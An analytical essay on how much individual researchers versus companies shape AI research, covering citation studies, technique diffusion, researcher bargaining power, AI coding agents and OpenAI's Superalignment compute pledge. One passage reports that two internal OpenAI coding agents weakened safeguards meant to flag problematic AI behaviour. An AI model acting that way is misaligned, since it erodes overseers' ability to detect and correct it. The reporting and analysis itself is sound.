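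This matters for placement, because a company may never share an employee's best work with outsiders. In the first leverage formula, the number of researchers the person affects could fall from thousands to a few hundred colleagues. Joining the company would then be worthwhile only if those colleagues mattered more than the wider field, or if the person could influence decisions about computing power that outsiders cannot.

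Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018, and found that students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was clearest when the professors had tenure, came from top universities or worked on deep learning. Gofman and Jin think the students probably learned less about AI. The result resembles Waldinger's in Germany, but start-ups are a narrow measure, since many students who never start a company go on to do research.

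An acquisition might be a better test of how an employer affects its researchers' work. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's staff came under a new owner without having applied to work there. Comparing their papers before and after the purchase with those of similar laboratories that remained independent would reduce selection bias, but not remove it, because Google chose which laboratory to buy and staff who disliked the new owner could leave. The comparison would also miss any work that DeepMind stopped publishing.

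The court rulings on trade secrets gave firms more influence over the choice of strategy. This suggests that organisations shape people's choices, especially when people can't easily leave. The hiring data show that people also bring their choices to organisations, and both could well be true of the same company.

### Laboratories that need expensive equipment

Most of these natural experiments come from academic biology and medicine, where professors choose their own projects and apply for their own grants. Azoulay and colleagues warn in the 2019 study that their findings may not apply where research needs costly, specialised equipment, because the rules for using it are likely to favour insiders. They tried to check this with the roughly one-tenth of subfields that rely heavily on large clinical trials. The effects were of similar size but imprecise, and research that relies on clinical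 trials is only roughly comparable to research that relies on data centres.

Frontier AI companies also differ from these university laboratories in who controls the resources after a researcher is gone. When a professor dies, rivals can apply for the grant money the professor would have won, but when a leading researcher leaves OpenAI, the company keeps the processors and its research chief decides who uses them next. Outsiders can't take the researcher's place unless the company hires them. A departing researcher's ideas may therefore survive for as long as management supports them, or disappear within a month if it doesn't. People who leave to found a rival company can avoid this dependence on management, but only if investors buy them processors.

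The fourfold difference between scientists and buildings in the German bombing study is a poor guide to the relative value of researchers and processors today. A mathematician in 1938 could work without a laboratory, and even a physicist often could, but an AI researcher who has lost access to computing power can't test an idea for a frontier model at all.

The findings probably apply best to AI research that is cheap to do and openly published, such as theory or experiments on small open-weight models. In those areas, a newcomer can challenge a famous researcher without asking anyone for processors, and a foundation grant can cover the full cost of a project. Even there, the timing may differ. The coauthors' losses took three or four years to show up, and the grants Myers studied influenced scientists for about as long. OpenAI's research leaders revise their list of projects every month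 or two, so the field could change several times before the effect of redirecting a researcher appeared in publications.

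## What publication records show about who sets the direction

Publications cover more AI researchers over more years than any other record, though they may be slow to show a change of topic. Most papers name their authors' employers, so researchers have used papers to measure how far companies have taken over from universities. This doesn't show whether groups or individuals matter more, because one person's idea can start at a company or a university. Answering that question requires tracing particular ideas from the people who had them to the people who used them.

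### Companies build the models, universities write the papers

*Study*, Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, summarises the best-known counts, which Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson published in *Science* in 2023. About a fifth of new AI PhDs from North American universities joined companies in 2004, and nearly 70 per cent did in 2020. Companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, companies working alone or with universities held the best result 62 per cent of the time before 2017 and 91 per cent of the time from 2020.

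Companies' share of notable AI models has stayed high. Stanford HAI counts 95 such models from 2025, of which companies built 87 on their own and universities built one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95. The flow of PhDs into companies seems to have levelled off. The Computing Research Association tracks a fixed set of 63 university departments, and 61 per cent of their new PhDs went to companies in 2025, about the same as in 2020. That figure covers all of computing, so the share for AI alone could be higher.

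Among 2024 AI publications with known author affiliations, universities produced 68 per cent and companies less than 12 per cent, according to Stanford HAI. The number of the year's 100 most-cited publications credited to companies fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. That fall is hard to interpret, because Google's name is on seven of the top 100 for 2024, so the count of six presumably leaves out work that companies did with universities. Companies may also be withholding the results that would have attracted the most citations.

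Counting papers suggests that professors set the direction of AI research, while counting models suggests that a few companies do. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) compared companies on several measures and found that Google, OpenAI and Meta led on the most important ones. Companies whose benchmarks define what counts as progress could also influence university research without hiring or paying anyone there. Eastwood reports that Ahmed worries that if companies' benchmarks prevail, young academics will follow the companies' lead instead of thinking about problems differently.

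### Did companies narrow the field?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this kind of influence in papers posted to arXiv up to August 2020. They identified 557 topics using a program that groups words by how often they occur in the same abstracts. They measured how evenly papers were spread across the topics, how different the topics were from one another, and a combination of the two.

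AI research became more diverse after 2012, as deep learning spread to new uses, but mostly stopped diversifying around 2017. On some measures, it may have narrowed slightly since then. This is a weaker finding than the paper's title suggests.

Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers from companies and 1,000 from elsewhere, and the companies' papers covered a narrower range of topics on every measure. Companies wrote relatively more about advertising, recommendation systems and the processors that deep learning needs, and relatively less about health, law and ethics. But they also wrote relatively more about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. That work is useful for safety, so a narrower range of topics doesn't always mean less attention to what can go wrong.

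The evidence that companies do narrower research than other organisations is weaker when individual organisations are compared. Klinger and colleagues ran 18 versions of this analysis on 188 organisations. The difference between companies and other organisations is statistically significant in only five versions, and in three others companies are slightly more diverse. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. These four universities wrote more papers with companies than almost any other universities did. Companies may have shaped the universities' interests, or may have looked for partners with interests like their own. Ahmed and Wahed found that leading universities gained from deep learning much as companies did. The top 50 published 40 more papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have.

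Klinger and colleagues describe their study as descriptive, and say that a causal test would require following researchers who start to collaborate with a company or move to one. They found that papers with at least one author from a company had about twice as many citations as others, and the ratio remained above two after they adjusted for topic, year and the number of institutions involved. If citations measure influence, a company that changes what it publishes will affect more outside researchers per paper than a typical university would.

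### Following an idea from paper to paper

Giziński and colleagues tried to measure influence more directly by treating ideas as "memes", phrases in abstracts such as "deep learning" that pass from one paper to the next. If 100 papers cite Google papers that use a phrase, and 30 of those 100 also use it, the phrase's "sticking factor" for Google is 0.3. The full meme score also accounts for how common the phrase is and how often it appears in papers that don't cite any earlier use of it.

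In about 166,000 papers, phrases from universities, large technology companies and other companies spread about equally well on average. But when Giziński and colleagues compared the same phrase across different sources, it spread best from the large technology companies and worst from universities. Universities produce far more phrases, which may explain why the two results differ.

The second result matters more for someone who wants to spread an idea, because the same idea seems to spread further from Google than from a university. However, Google's researchers may be good at picking ideas that are about to become popular anyway. The method is also crude, since about a fifth of the highest-scoring phrases were unrelated to AI or meaningless, including "paper" and "results".

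Other evidence suggests that universities are better at producing unusual ideas than at getting people to notice them. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, examined conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Among papers from 2015, those written only by company researchers were 74 per cent more likely than purely academic ones to be in the most-cited tenth five years later. Academic papers were more likely to combine references that rarely appear together, which Liang and colleagues treat as a sign of novelty. On that measure, the median academic paper of 2020 scored 2.8 times as high as the median company paper. Academics who worked with companies gained citations, but their joint papers were less novel than purely academic ones.

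A paper can also have an odd list of references because it is muddled. Still, the pattern fits the economic model in which universities let scientists explore and companies concentrate on work that is close to paying off.

### What citations and employers leave out

Researchers may cite a paper because they built on it, or because they want to criticise it, compare their results with it or please a reviewer. Influence can also leave no citation. An engineer who uses a published technique in a company's secret model doesn't cite anyone, and nobody outside the company can count that use.

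Databases of papers miss ideas that people publish in other ways. Giziński and colleagues mention that the usual indexes exclude Anthropic's publications, many of which appear on its own websites with interactive features. Their data, like Klinger's and Liang's, stop in 2020, before most of the work on today's language models.

Labelling papers by employer also makes it harder to tell whether individuals or groups set the direction. A paper from Google counts towards Google whether managers commissioned the work or one employee did it against their advice. If that employee moves to a start-up and continues the work, the records show two organisations with a similar interest, although one person was responsible for both.

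### Four techniques from origin to adoption

Tracing a few techniques gets around some of these problems. All four in the table are now in wide use.

| Technique | Who developed it | First publication | Early use elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Eight researchers at Google | Preprint, June 2017 | OpenAI's first GPT model, June 2018 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Jianlin Su, at Zhuiyi Technology in China | Blog posts in Chinese, then a preprint with colleagues, April 2021 | EleutherAI's GPT-J, June 2021 |
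| Muon optimiser | Keller Jordan, with outside collaborators | Code and online posts from October 2024, blog post in December | Moonshot AI's Moonlight model, February 2025 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | OpenAI, then DeepSeek and others | OpenAI's announcement without the method, September 2024; DeepSeek's preprint, January 2025 | Copies by universities and companies within weeks |

The transformer is a neural network that compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. The recurrent networks it replaced read one word after another, which made poor use of processors that can do thousands of calculations in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need*, the preprint that introduced the transformer, describes its eight authors as equal contributors listed in random order. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, proposed relying entirely on "attention", the mechanism that makes the comparisons.

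Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already described attention in a 2014 paper. Researchers at Facebook had just published a translation system without recurrence, so another team might have reached something like the transformer within a few years. The largest model in the experiments took three and a half days to train on eight processors, which is little computing power by today's standards. A small group therefore mattered most at the start, and computing power mattered more later, when OpenAI and Google trained much larger transformers. All eight inventors had left Google by the end of 2023, but by then the company's research depended on their idea.

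Rotary position embeddings come much closer to being one person's work. A transformer needs a way to track the order of words. Su's method represents each word as a set of arrows and turns them by an angle that depends on the word's position. If each position adds an angle θ, a word at position m turns by mθ and a word at position n by nθ. When the model compares the two words, their positions affect the result only through the difference, (m − n)θ. Two words at positions 5 and 7 therefore have the same positional relationship as they would at 105 and 107.

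Su worked for a small company and explained the idea on a personal blog in Chinese. Members of EleutherAI, the volunteer collective, tested it and wrote an English account in April 2021. Google used the method in its PaLM model a year later, and Meta used it in LLaMA in 2023. As far as the public record shows, nobody had to persuade either company's leadership. Su's idea still depended on a group to explain it in English, and it might have spread more slowly without EleutherAI.

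Muon spread even faster. It is an optimiser, a procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. A few directions tend to dominate the adjustments that most optimisers make to a layer of the network, and Muon rescales the adjustments so that all directions count about equally. Jordan developed it for an online contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight processors, and it cut the record time by about a quarter. Anyone can run a contest entry's code, so the result is hard to fake. Jordan has argued that this is better evidence than a paper with impressive graphs, because many published optimisers had turned out not to help.

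Eleven weeks after Jordan's blog post, Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed only about half as much computing power as the standard optimiser to train a language model. Moonshot had to make two changes before the method worked well on larger models. Su, who had moved to Moonshot, co-wrote the paper. Moonshot later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Jordan went to work for OpenAI. An individual and a few collaborators came up with the idea, but they needed a company's processors to show that it would work at scale.

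Reinforcement learning for reasoning depended much more on organisations. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the approaches that led to correct answers more likely. In DeepSeek's version, the model tries each problem several times, and the credit for each attempt is its score minus the average. If four of 16 attempts are right and a right answer scores 1, the average is 0.25, so right answers get 0.75 and wrong ones get -0.25, before an adjustment for how much the scores vary.

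OpenAI kept funding the approach while, according to Mark Chen, it was unpopular inside the company. Its announcement of the o1 model in September 2024 showed that the approach worked but did not explain how to do it. DeepSeek published its own method four months later, and Moonshot described a similar one the same week. Merton called such independent, nearly simultaneous discoveries "multiples". This one suggests that the laboratories had become highly replaceable once everyone knew the approach could succeed.

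Individuals still contributed. The 2024 paper that introduced DeepSeek's way of assigning credit during training had three lead authors, all of them interns. But the company chose to train a large model this way and then publish the details.

The two techniques that owe most to individuals, rotary embeddings and Muon, made existing work more efficient or better but did little to change what laboratories were trying to do. Companies adopted Su's and Jordan's ideas because they served aims the companies already had. The transformer and reasoning models changed the direction of research by drawing people away from other methods and creating new problems to study. Four cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest caution about treating the rapid spread of a technical improvement as evidence that one researcher can redirect a field.

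These four are also among the most successful ideas of their time, while most posted ideas go unused. Researchers produced about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. In the data that Giziński and colleagues used, nearly two thirds of purely academic papers had no citations from other papers in the set.

### How much progress came from a few innovations

Several researchers have tried to measure how much each technique contributed to progress in language models, usually by comparing the computing power needed to reach the same performance with and without it. A technique that halves the computing power needed has a gain of 2, and gains from different techniques multiply. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better techniques had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

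In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much more computing power the model then needed. Replacing most components, including the position encoding, changed the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older recurrent network, but the modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient.

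The transformer's advantage over the recurrent network grew with computing power. It was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of performance, 29 times at a more demanding one, and by extrapolation about 77 times at the scale of large training runs in 2017. The transformer was therefore most useful to whoever could train the largest models.

At the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better way of dividing computing power between larger models and more training data, which DeepMind published in 2022, contributed a further factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these give about 1,300, which leaves a factor of 2.6 for everything else in the reconstruction. Because gains multiply, they are usually compared by their logarithms, and on that basis the two innovations account for 88 per cent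 of the total gain.

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so the figures for 2023 rely on a very long extrapolation. The reconstruction leaves out improvements in training data, which are hard to measure, and ends before reasoning models. It also falls short of the 22,000 it was meant to explain, although another researcher, Whitfill, argues that the original estimate may be about ten times too high.

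If the broad result is right, a few ideas matter far more than the rest, and company teams produced the two that matter most. DeepMind's team trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between model size and data, which few university laboratories could have afforded. Their finding also corrected advice in a 2020 paper by OpenAI researchers, which for two years had probably led other developers to make their models too large for the data they used.

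A company will test an idea from a stranger's blog post because even a small gain can save a lot of money. Making training 1.3 times as efficient, for example, would save about $23 million on a $100 million run.

### What companies have stopped publishing

All four techniques spread because somebody published them, and the companies that train the best models now publish less. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The *Washington Post* reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff a month earlier that Google would hold back papers until it had turned the work into products.

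DeepMind went further, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and tightening its internal reviews. One researcher there told the newspaper they could not imagine Google releasing the transformer paper now. Former staff also said DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. If the former staff are right, the limits affect safety research as well as commercially valuable methods.

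AI models have become harder to study. Stanford HAI found that developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and made it fully open source for only four. In 2020, about half of the models had open code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how large their leading models are, how much data they train them on or how long they train them.

Chinese developers have filled part of the gap. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gives the number of parameters (671 billion), the amount of training text and the processor time, and explains the design in detail. Moonshot described the changes that made the Muon optimizer work on large models. But DeepSeek did not release V3's training text, so outsiders can't repeat the training exactly. Alibaba has released many open models but kept the weights of its largest 2025 model, Qwen3-Max, private.

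This openness is also a company policy, and a company can reverse it. Researchers who rely on Chinese models to test their ideas depend on decisions by a handful of executives in Beijing and Hangzhou. Someone who wanted to preserve what individual researchers can do might reasonably spend some effort trying to influence those executives.

### How far one person's idea can travel

Posting a paper has also become slightly harder. On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Its *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* describes the cap as a temporary response to AI, after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363. *Times Higher Education* reported that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152. That is about 1,360 a day across all subjects.

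Few people working alone finish more than two good papers a month, so the cap on submissions should rarely stop them. Because the cap applies to each submitter, a laboratory of fifty people may be able to divide its submissions among its members, which a prolific researcher with no co-authors can't do. The number of competing papers is a bigger obstacle. A preprint by an unknown researcher has to stand out among hundreds posted the same day, and readers who can't check them all may choose by famous names and employers.

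Su and Jordan avoided this problem by offering something others could test in an afternoon. Safety claims are rarely so quick to check, and testing some of them takes a model that only a frontier company has. A safety researcher outside the companies will therefore reach more people with working code and a clear measurement on an open-weight model than with even a very good argument.

Although the companies keep their own research secret, their staff still read outside preprints and blogs, and can use what they find without telling anyone. The inventor of a method may never learn that it worked, or that it failed on a model a thousand times larger, and so can't improve it. Publication records can therefore miss even a large influence by an outsider, so they understate how much individual researchers affect the direction of AI. This also makes it harder for a foundation to tell which of the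 people it supports are having any effect.

Company employees can test ideas on far larger models than outside researchers can, but they need the company's permission to share what they learn. Suppose 50 people at a company work on a safety problem and 500 people work on it elsewhere. Publishing a method would let it reach all 550 people instead of only the 50 at the company. Persuading a single employee to develop the method leaves the decision to publish with the employer. If the company agreed to publish its safety methods by default, even while keeping its other methods secret, the work of all its current and future safety researchers would reach more people.

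## How scarce researchers are and how far AI can replace them

An employee who wants to publish a safety method needs the employer's permission, but one who is hard to replace can make that permission a condition of staying. In 2025 AI companies were competing for very few such people. Reuters reported estimates that between a few dozen and about a thousand people could determine whether a company's AI research succeeds or fails.

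A researcher's bargaining power depends on how good the best available replacement is and what salary that person would accept. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $50 million a year to a company, and the best replacement would do work worth $40 million for a salary of $1 million. Hiring the replacement would leave the company $39 million ahead, so it gains by keeping the researcher at any salary below $11 million. If a rival offers $8 million, the researcher and the company have $3 million left to bargain over. But if an equally good replacement would take the job for $1 million, the company has no reason to pay more than that, however valuable the work is.

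Scarce researchers can bargain for more money or for more control over their work. Often both sides will prefer money. If letting a researcher choose their own project would cost the company $5 million, and the researcher would give up only $1 million in pay for that choice, both are better off agreeing on a $2 million raise. Scarcity then makes the researcher richer without changing the direction of research. Scarcity is more likely to change the direction when the researcher cares a great deal about the work, or asks for something the company has little reason to refuse, such as permission to publish a safety test.

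In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tried to measure how much pay scientists give up for this kind of freedom. The paper is the source of the 20 to 30 per cent pay gap that Aghion and colleagues cite. Stern surveyed biologists and compared each person's offers from employers that let their researchers publish with the same person's offers from employers that didn't. Comparing different people's salaries would have hidden the gap, because the best scientists tend to get better offers of every kind.

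The biologists may have accepted lower pay partly because publishing would help them get their next job. That motive matters in AI too. As AI companies publish less, they find it harder to tell which of their rivals' researchers are exceptional, so researchers who made their names before the secrecy began may keep more bargaining power than equally good colleagues who arrived later.

### A few famous researchers and everyone else

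Meta drove up pay for AI researchers in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief told employees that only a few people in leadership roles could expect such terms, according to *The Verge*. Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on large AI models, left for Meta in July for a package that Bloomberg put at more than $200 million over several years. The *New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer of about $125 million over four years, then joined after Meta roughly doubled it.

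Some researchers wanted more than money. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that OpenAI had not made him the best financial offer, but he joined because it would put people and computing power behind the research he wanted to do. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that recruits asked for as few direct reports and as many processors as possible. Shengjia Zhao, one of several researchers who left OpenAI for Meta that summer, became chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory. Such researchers can bargain over what a company works on, at least before they sign.

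Some ordinary staff gained from the competition. *The Verge* reported in August 2025 that OpenAI was giving special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company would not match Meta's offers to individuals, because it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg had picked their name. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division but spared the group that contained its expensive new recruits.

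Researchers' bargaining power also depends on being free to leave. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used such agreements in Britain to keep some departing staff from joining rivals for up to a year. AI research changes a lot in a year, so even a famous researcher is less attractive to a rival that has to wait that long.

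A researcher whom several companies are trying to hire can ask for a lot, while most of their colleagues need to act together to have much influence. Anyone trying to persuade individual researchers would benefit from knowing which ones companies are competing to hire.

### What the companies measure

AI could make researchers easier to replace. OpenAI's staff now hand much of their work to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, by the company's measurements, agents needed no human intervention to complete 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

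The percentages cover the tasks researchers chose to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that the comparison can't separate better agents from changes in what people assign to them. The figures understate the agents' improvement if researchers now delegate more ambitious tasks, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail.

Success also depends on the type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79 per cent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time when they wrote code for running finished models. Research also involves many tasks in sequence. If each of ten tasks had an independent 46 per cent chance of succeeding without help, all ten would succeed only about once in 2,400 attempts. At 79 per cent, they would all succeed about once in eleven. Someone still has to supervise the agents,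 although one person can supervise several.

Other figures measure how much researchers use agents. According to OpenAI, by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by October this had risen to $2,400. That is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, though part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher's AI tools produced more than 50 times as much text and code in June 2026 as in November 2025. All these totals are a poor guide to how much research the agents did, because an agent that runs for six hours and makes no progress still adds to them.

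The OpenAI figure most relevant to the direction of research may be the share of its agents' output that was high-level planning, such as deciding what to work on. That share was minimal, and the agents were mostly carrying out plans that people had made. But a short answer can influence a big decision, so measuring planning by its length may understate how much researchers rely on agents for advice.

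Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that AI made 91.3 per cent of Google DeepMind's internal code changes as of September 2026. But only 11.9 per cent of requests to merge new code into the shared codebase were "fully autonomous", meaning that the AI needed fewer than three rounds of human instructions. The other 88.1 per cent could range from changes that needed a few brief corrections to ones where an engineer rewrote the most important part. A trivial fix also counts as much as a new training method. The 88.1 per cent therefore shows that people were usually involved, but not how difficult their work was or how many of them the company needed.

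Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, concludes that the whole process of AI research and development had not sped up significantly, and that humans stayed involved as parts of it were automated. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, considered AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent progress. Both accounts could be true if agents are doing a lot of useful work but the remaining problems are getting harder, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The company also has reasons to sound more confident in an interview than in a safety report.

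Anthropic's research seems to have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI (as reported in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

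Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI, which requires progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

None of this directly measures how easily a company could replace its researchers. A company can double its pace of research with the same staff and still struggle badly if they leave.

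### Fewer people who know and decide

Employees have influence because a company needs their work and because they know what it is doing. Automation could weaken both. Agents are cheaper than engineers for a growing number of tasks, and a company that keeps people on those tasks out of loyalty may fall behind competitors that don't. Even if nobody loses their job, managers may give agents the important work and leave people with the rest, which would make a threat to resign less effective.

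If agents did most of the work, fewer people would also see the results of a worrying experiment. An executive who wants to train a model to serve a secret purpose now probably needs the cooperation, or at least the silence, of many employees. With agents, two or three people might be enough. Fewer people could then warn boards, regulators or journalists, and a group that small would be easier to bribe or intimidate. Research directors and executives would probably keep their influence longest, so outsiders would have more reason to approach them and less reason to approach engineers.

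How much bargaining power researchers lose to AI agents depends on whether colleagues can take over a departing researcher's agents. A company with 500 researchers who each supervise three agents would have 2,000 workers, if an agent's day of work counts as equal to a person's. If 100 researchers resign and the other 400 can supervise all 1,500 agents, at 3.75 each, the company loses only 5 per cent of its workers. If the remaining researchers are already supervising as many agents as they can, 300 agents also stand idle and the company loses 20 per cent, the same share it would have lost without any agents.

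The researchers who remain may also become more important. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and increasingly limit progress. If 50 people directed work that once needed 500, each would direct ten times as large a share, and persuading one would have ten times the effect, other things being equal. But the company would choose which 50 to keep, and might choose those who seldom object. Their influence would also last only as long as the company let them use its agents and processors.

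Human review may stay necessary because companies can't yet trust AI agents. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. AI writes three quarters of Google's new code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, and the company's developers still review it. A reviewer can refuse to approve a dangerous change and warn others about it. But reviewing code gives people little say over which projects the company starts, and those who have to approve hundreds of changes a day may stop reading them carefully.

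People were still changing the direction of OpenAI's research as automation spread. The company's count of contributions to safety and alignment work, measured in workweeks, rose 77 per cent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any area it tracked. OpenAI links this to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The count is a rough proxy for effort and doesn't record whether the staff who moved had asked to or been told to.

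### If computing power is the bottleneck

A company with plenty of AI agents may still lack the computing power to test their ideas. OpenAI says that computing power already limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. When asked a hypothetical question, its median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. This suggests that researchers value a tenth of their computing power somewhat more than a tenth of their colleagues, although their answers may not predict how they would cope with such a loss.

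Agents also need computing power to run. At October's list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents would cost about $600,000 over 250 working days. For a researcher at the 90th percentile, who used $23,000 a day, they would cost nearly $6 million. The company presumably pays much less than list price to run its own models, but it still controls the supply of computing power. A manager who dislikes a project can cut the agents working on it without transferring any people.

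A company can redirect its processors quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model after finding that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, in the workloads OpenAI studied, the processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss, so total use barely changed. A rule that restricts one kind of research therefore also needs to address how the freed computing power is used.

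Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that AI agents at Google DeepMind control part of the company's computing power and decide which experiments to run with it for the next Gemini model. Google has not disclosed how large that part is. At 2 per cent, the agents would be a minor addition to the research staff, but at 40 per cent they might decide more about what the company tests than most of its employees do.

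Computing power isn't the only constraint so far. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Scarce computing power can also make researchers with good judgment more valuable. If anyone can get a hundred ideas from an agent but the company only has the computing power to test three at full scale, it will pay a lot for someone who can usually pick the best three. This would favour the small group of researchers who were already in demand in 2025, but do little for the engineers who used to build the experiments.

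AI agents might strengthen individual researchers outside the companies. A professor who couldn't afford a team of engineers might need only a few agents and a grant to publish working code that companies would test. Most universities couldn't afford a budget like that of OpenAI's median researcher, but many useful experiments on small open-weight models should need far less.

### Signs that staff are losing influence

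A fall in the number of researchers wouldn't prove that staff had lost influence, because those who remained might each have more. Pay is also an unclear sign of influence, since a company may pay well for skill while ignoring its employees' opinions.

It would be more telling if companies stopped making concessions. Famous recruits would no longer get to choose their projects or bargain for processors, and managers would turn down collective requests from other employees that they would once have granted. In 2026, when agents were already doing much of the work, OpenAI employees were still claiming credit for a change in the company's politics.

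The strongest evidence would come from what happens after researchers leave. When a research team resigns, its company could record how long the project stalls, how many replacements it hires and how much of the work AI agents take over. It could compare the delay with delays after similar departures in 2024 or 2025, and with progress on projects that lost nobody. If the delays shrank from six months to two weeks, researchers would have much less influence through resigning. Only the companies have these records, and they have little reason to tell employees how easily they could be replaced.

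## Cases of changing AI companies through leaders, rules and outside pressure

Companies rarely reveal how much a resignation slowed their work, but they make many of their promises in public. Outsiders can compare those promises with what the companies later did and see how long each change lasted.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company aimed to solve the problem in four years and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). One of the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever, was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a board member, so the project had support near the top of the company. The other, Jan Leike, already ran OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend.

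Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to a fifth. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra processors between budgets. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024, ten months into the four-year plan, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

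The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year. The difference is large for a growing company. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled its supply every year. Giving the team five units a year would use 5 per cent of the total in the first year but only 0.6 per cent in the fourth, and OpenAI could still say it had kept its word. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal that companies log and disclose what they use their processors for, outsiders could at least have seen which version OpenAI was following.

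Sutskever had voted for Sam Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 and never returned to work. Five of the sources said the team's trouble getting processors grew worse from then on, because nobody left on it had enough standing to argue for them. Another said the trouble had been there from the start. The five accounts suggest that the pledge depended on Sutskever's position in the company, while the sixth suggests that it had little force even when he was in favour.

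Twenty-five people working for ten and a half months comes to about 22 researcher-years. An outsider would get the same amount of work by individually persuading five or six researchers to change topic for four years each. The gain was smaller than that, because some of the team came from OpenAI's earlier alignment group and would probably have done similar work anyway. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits safety researchers inside the companies with winning significant computing power for alignment, but OpenAI's pledge is a reason to ask how much of that computing power they received.

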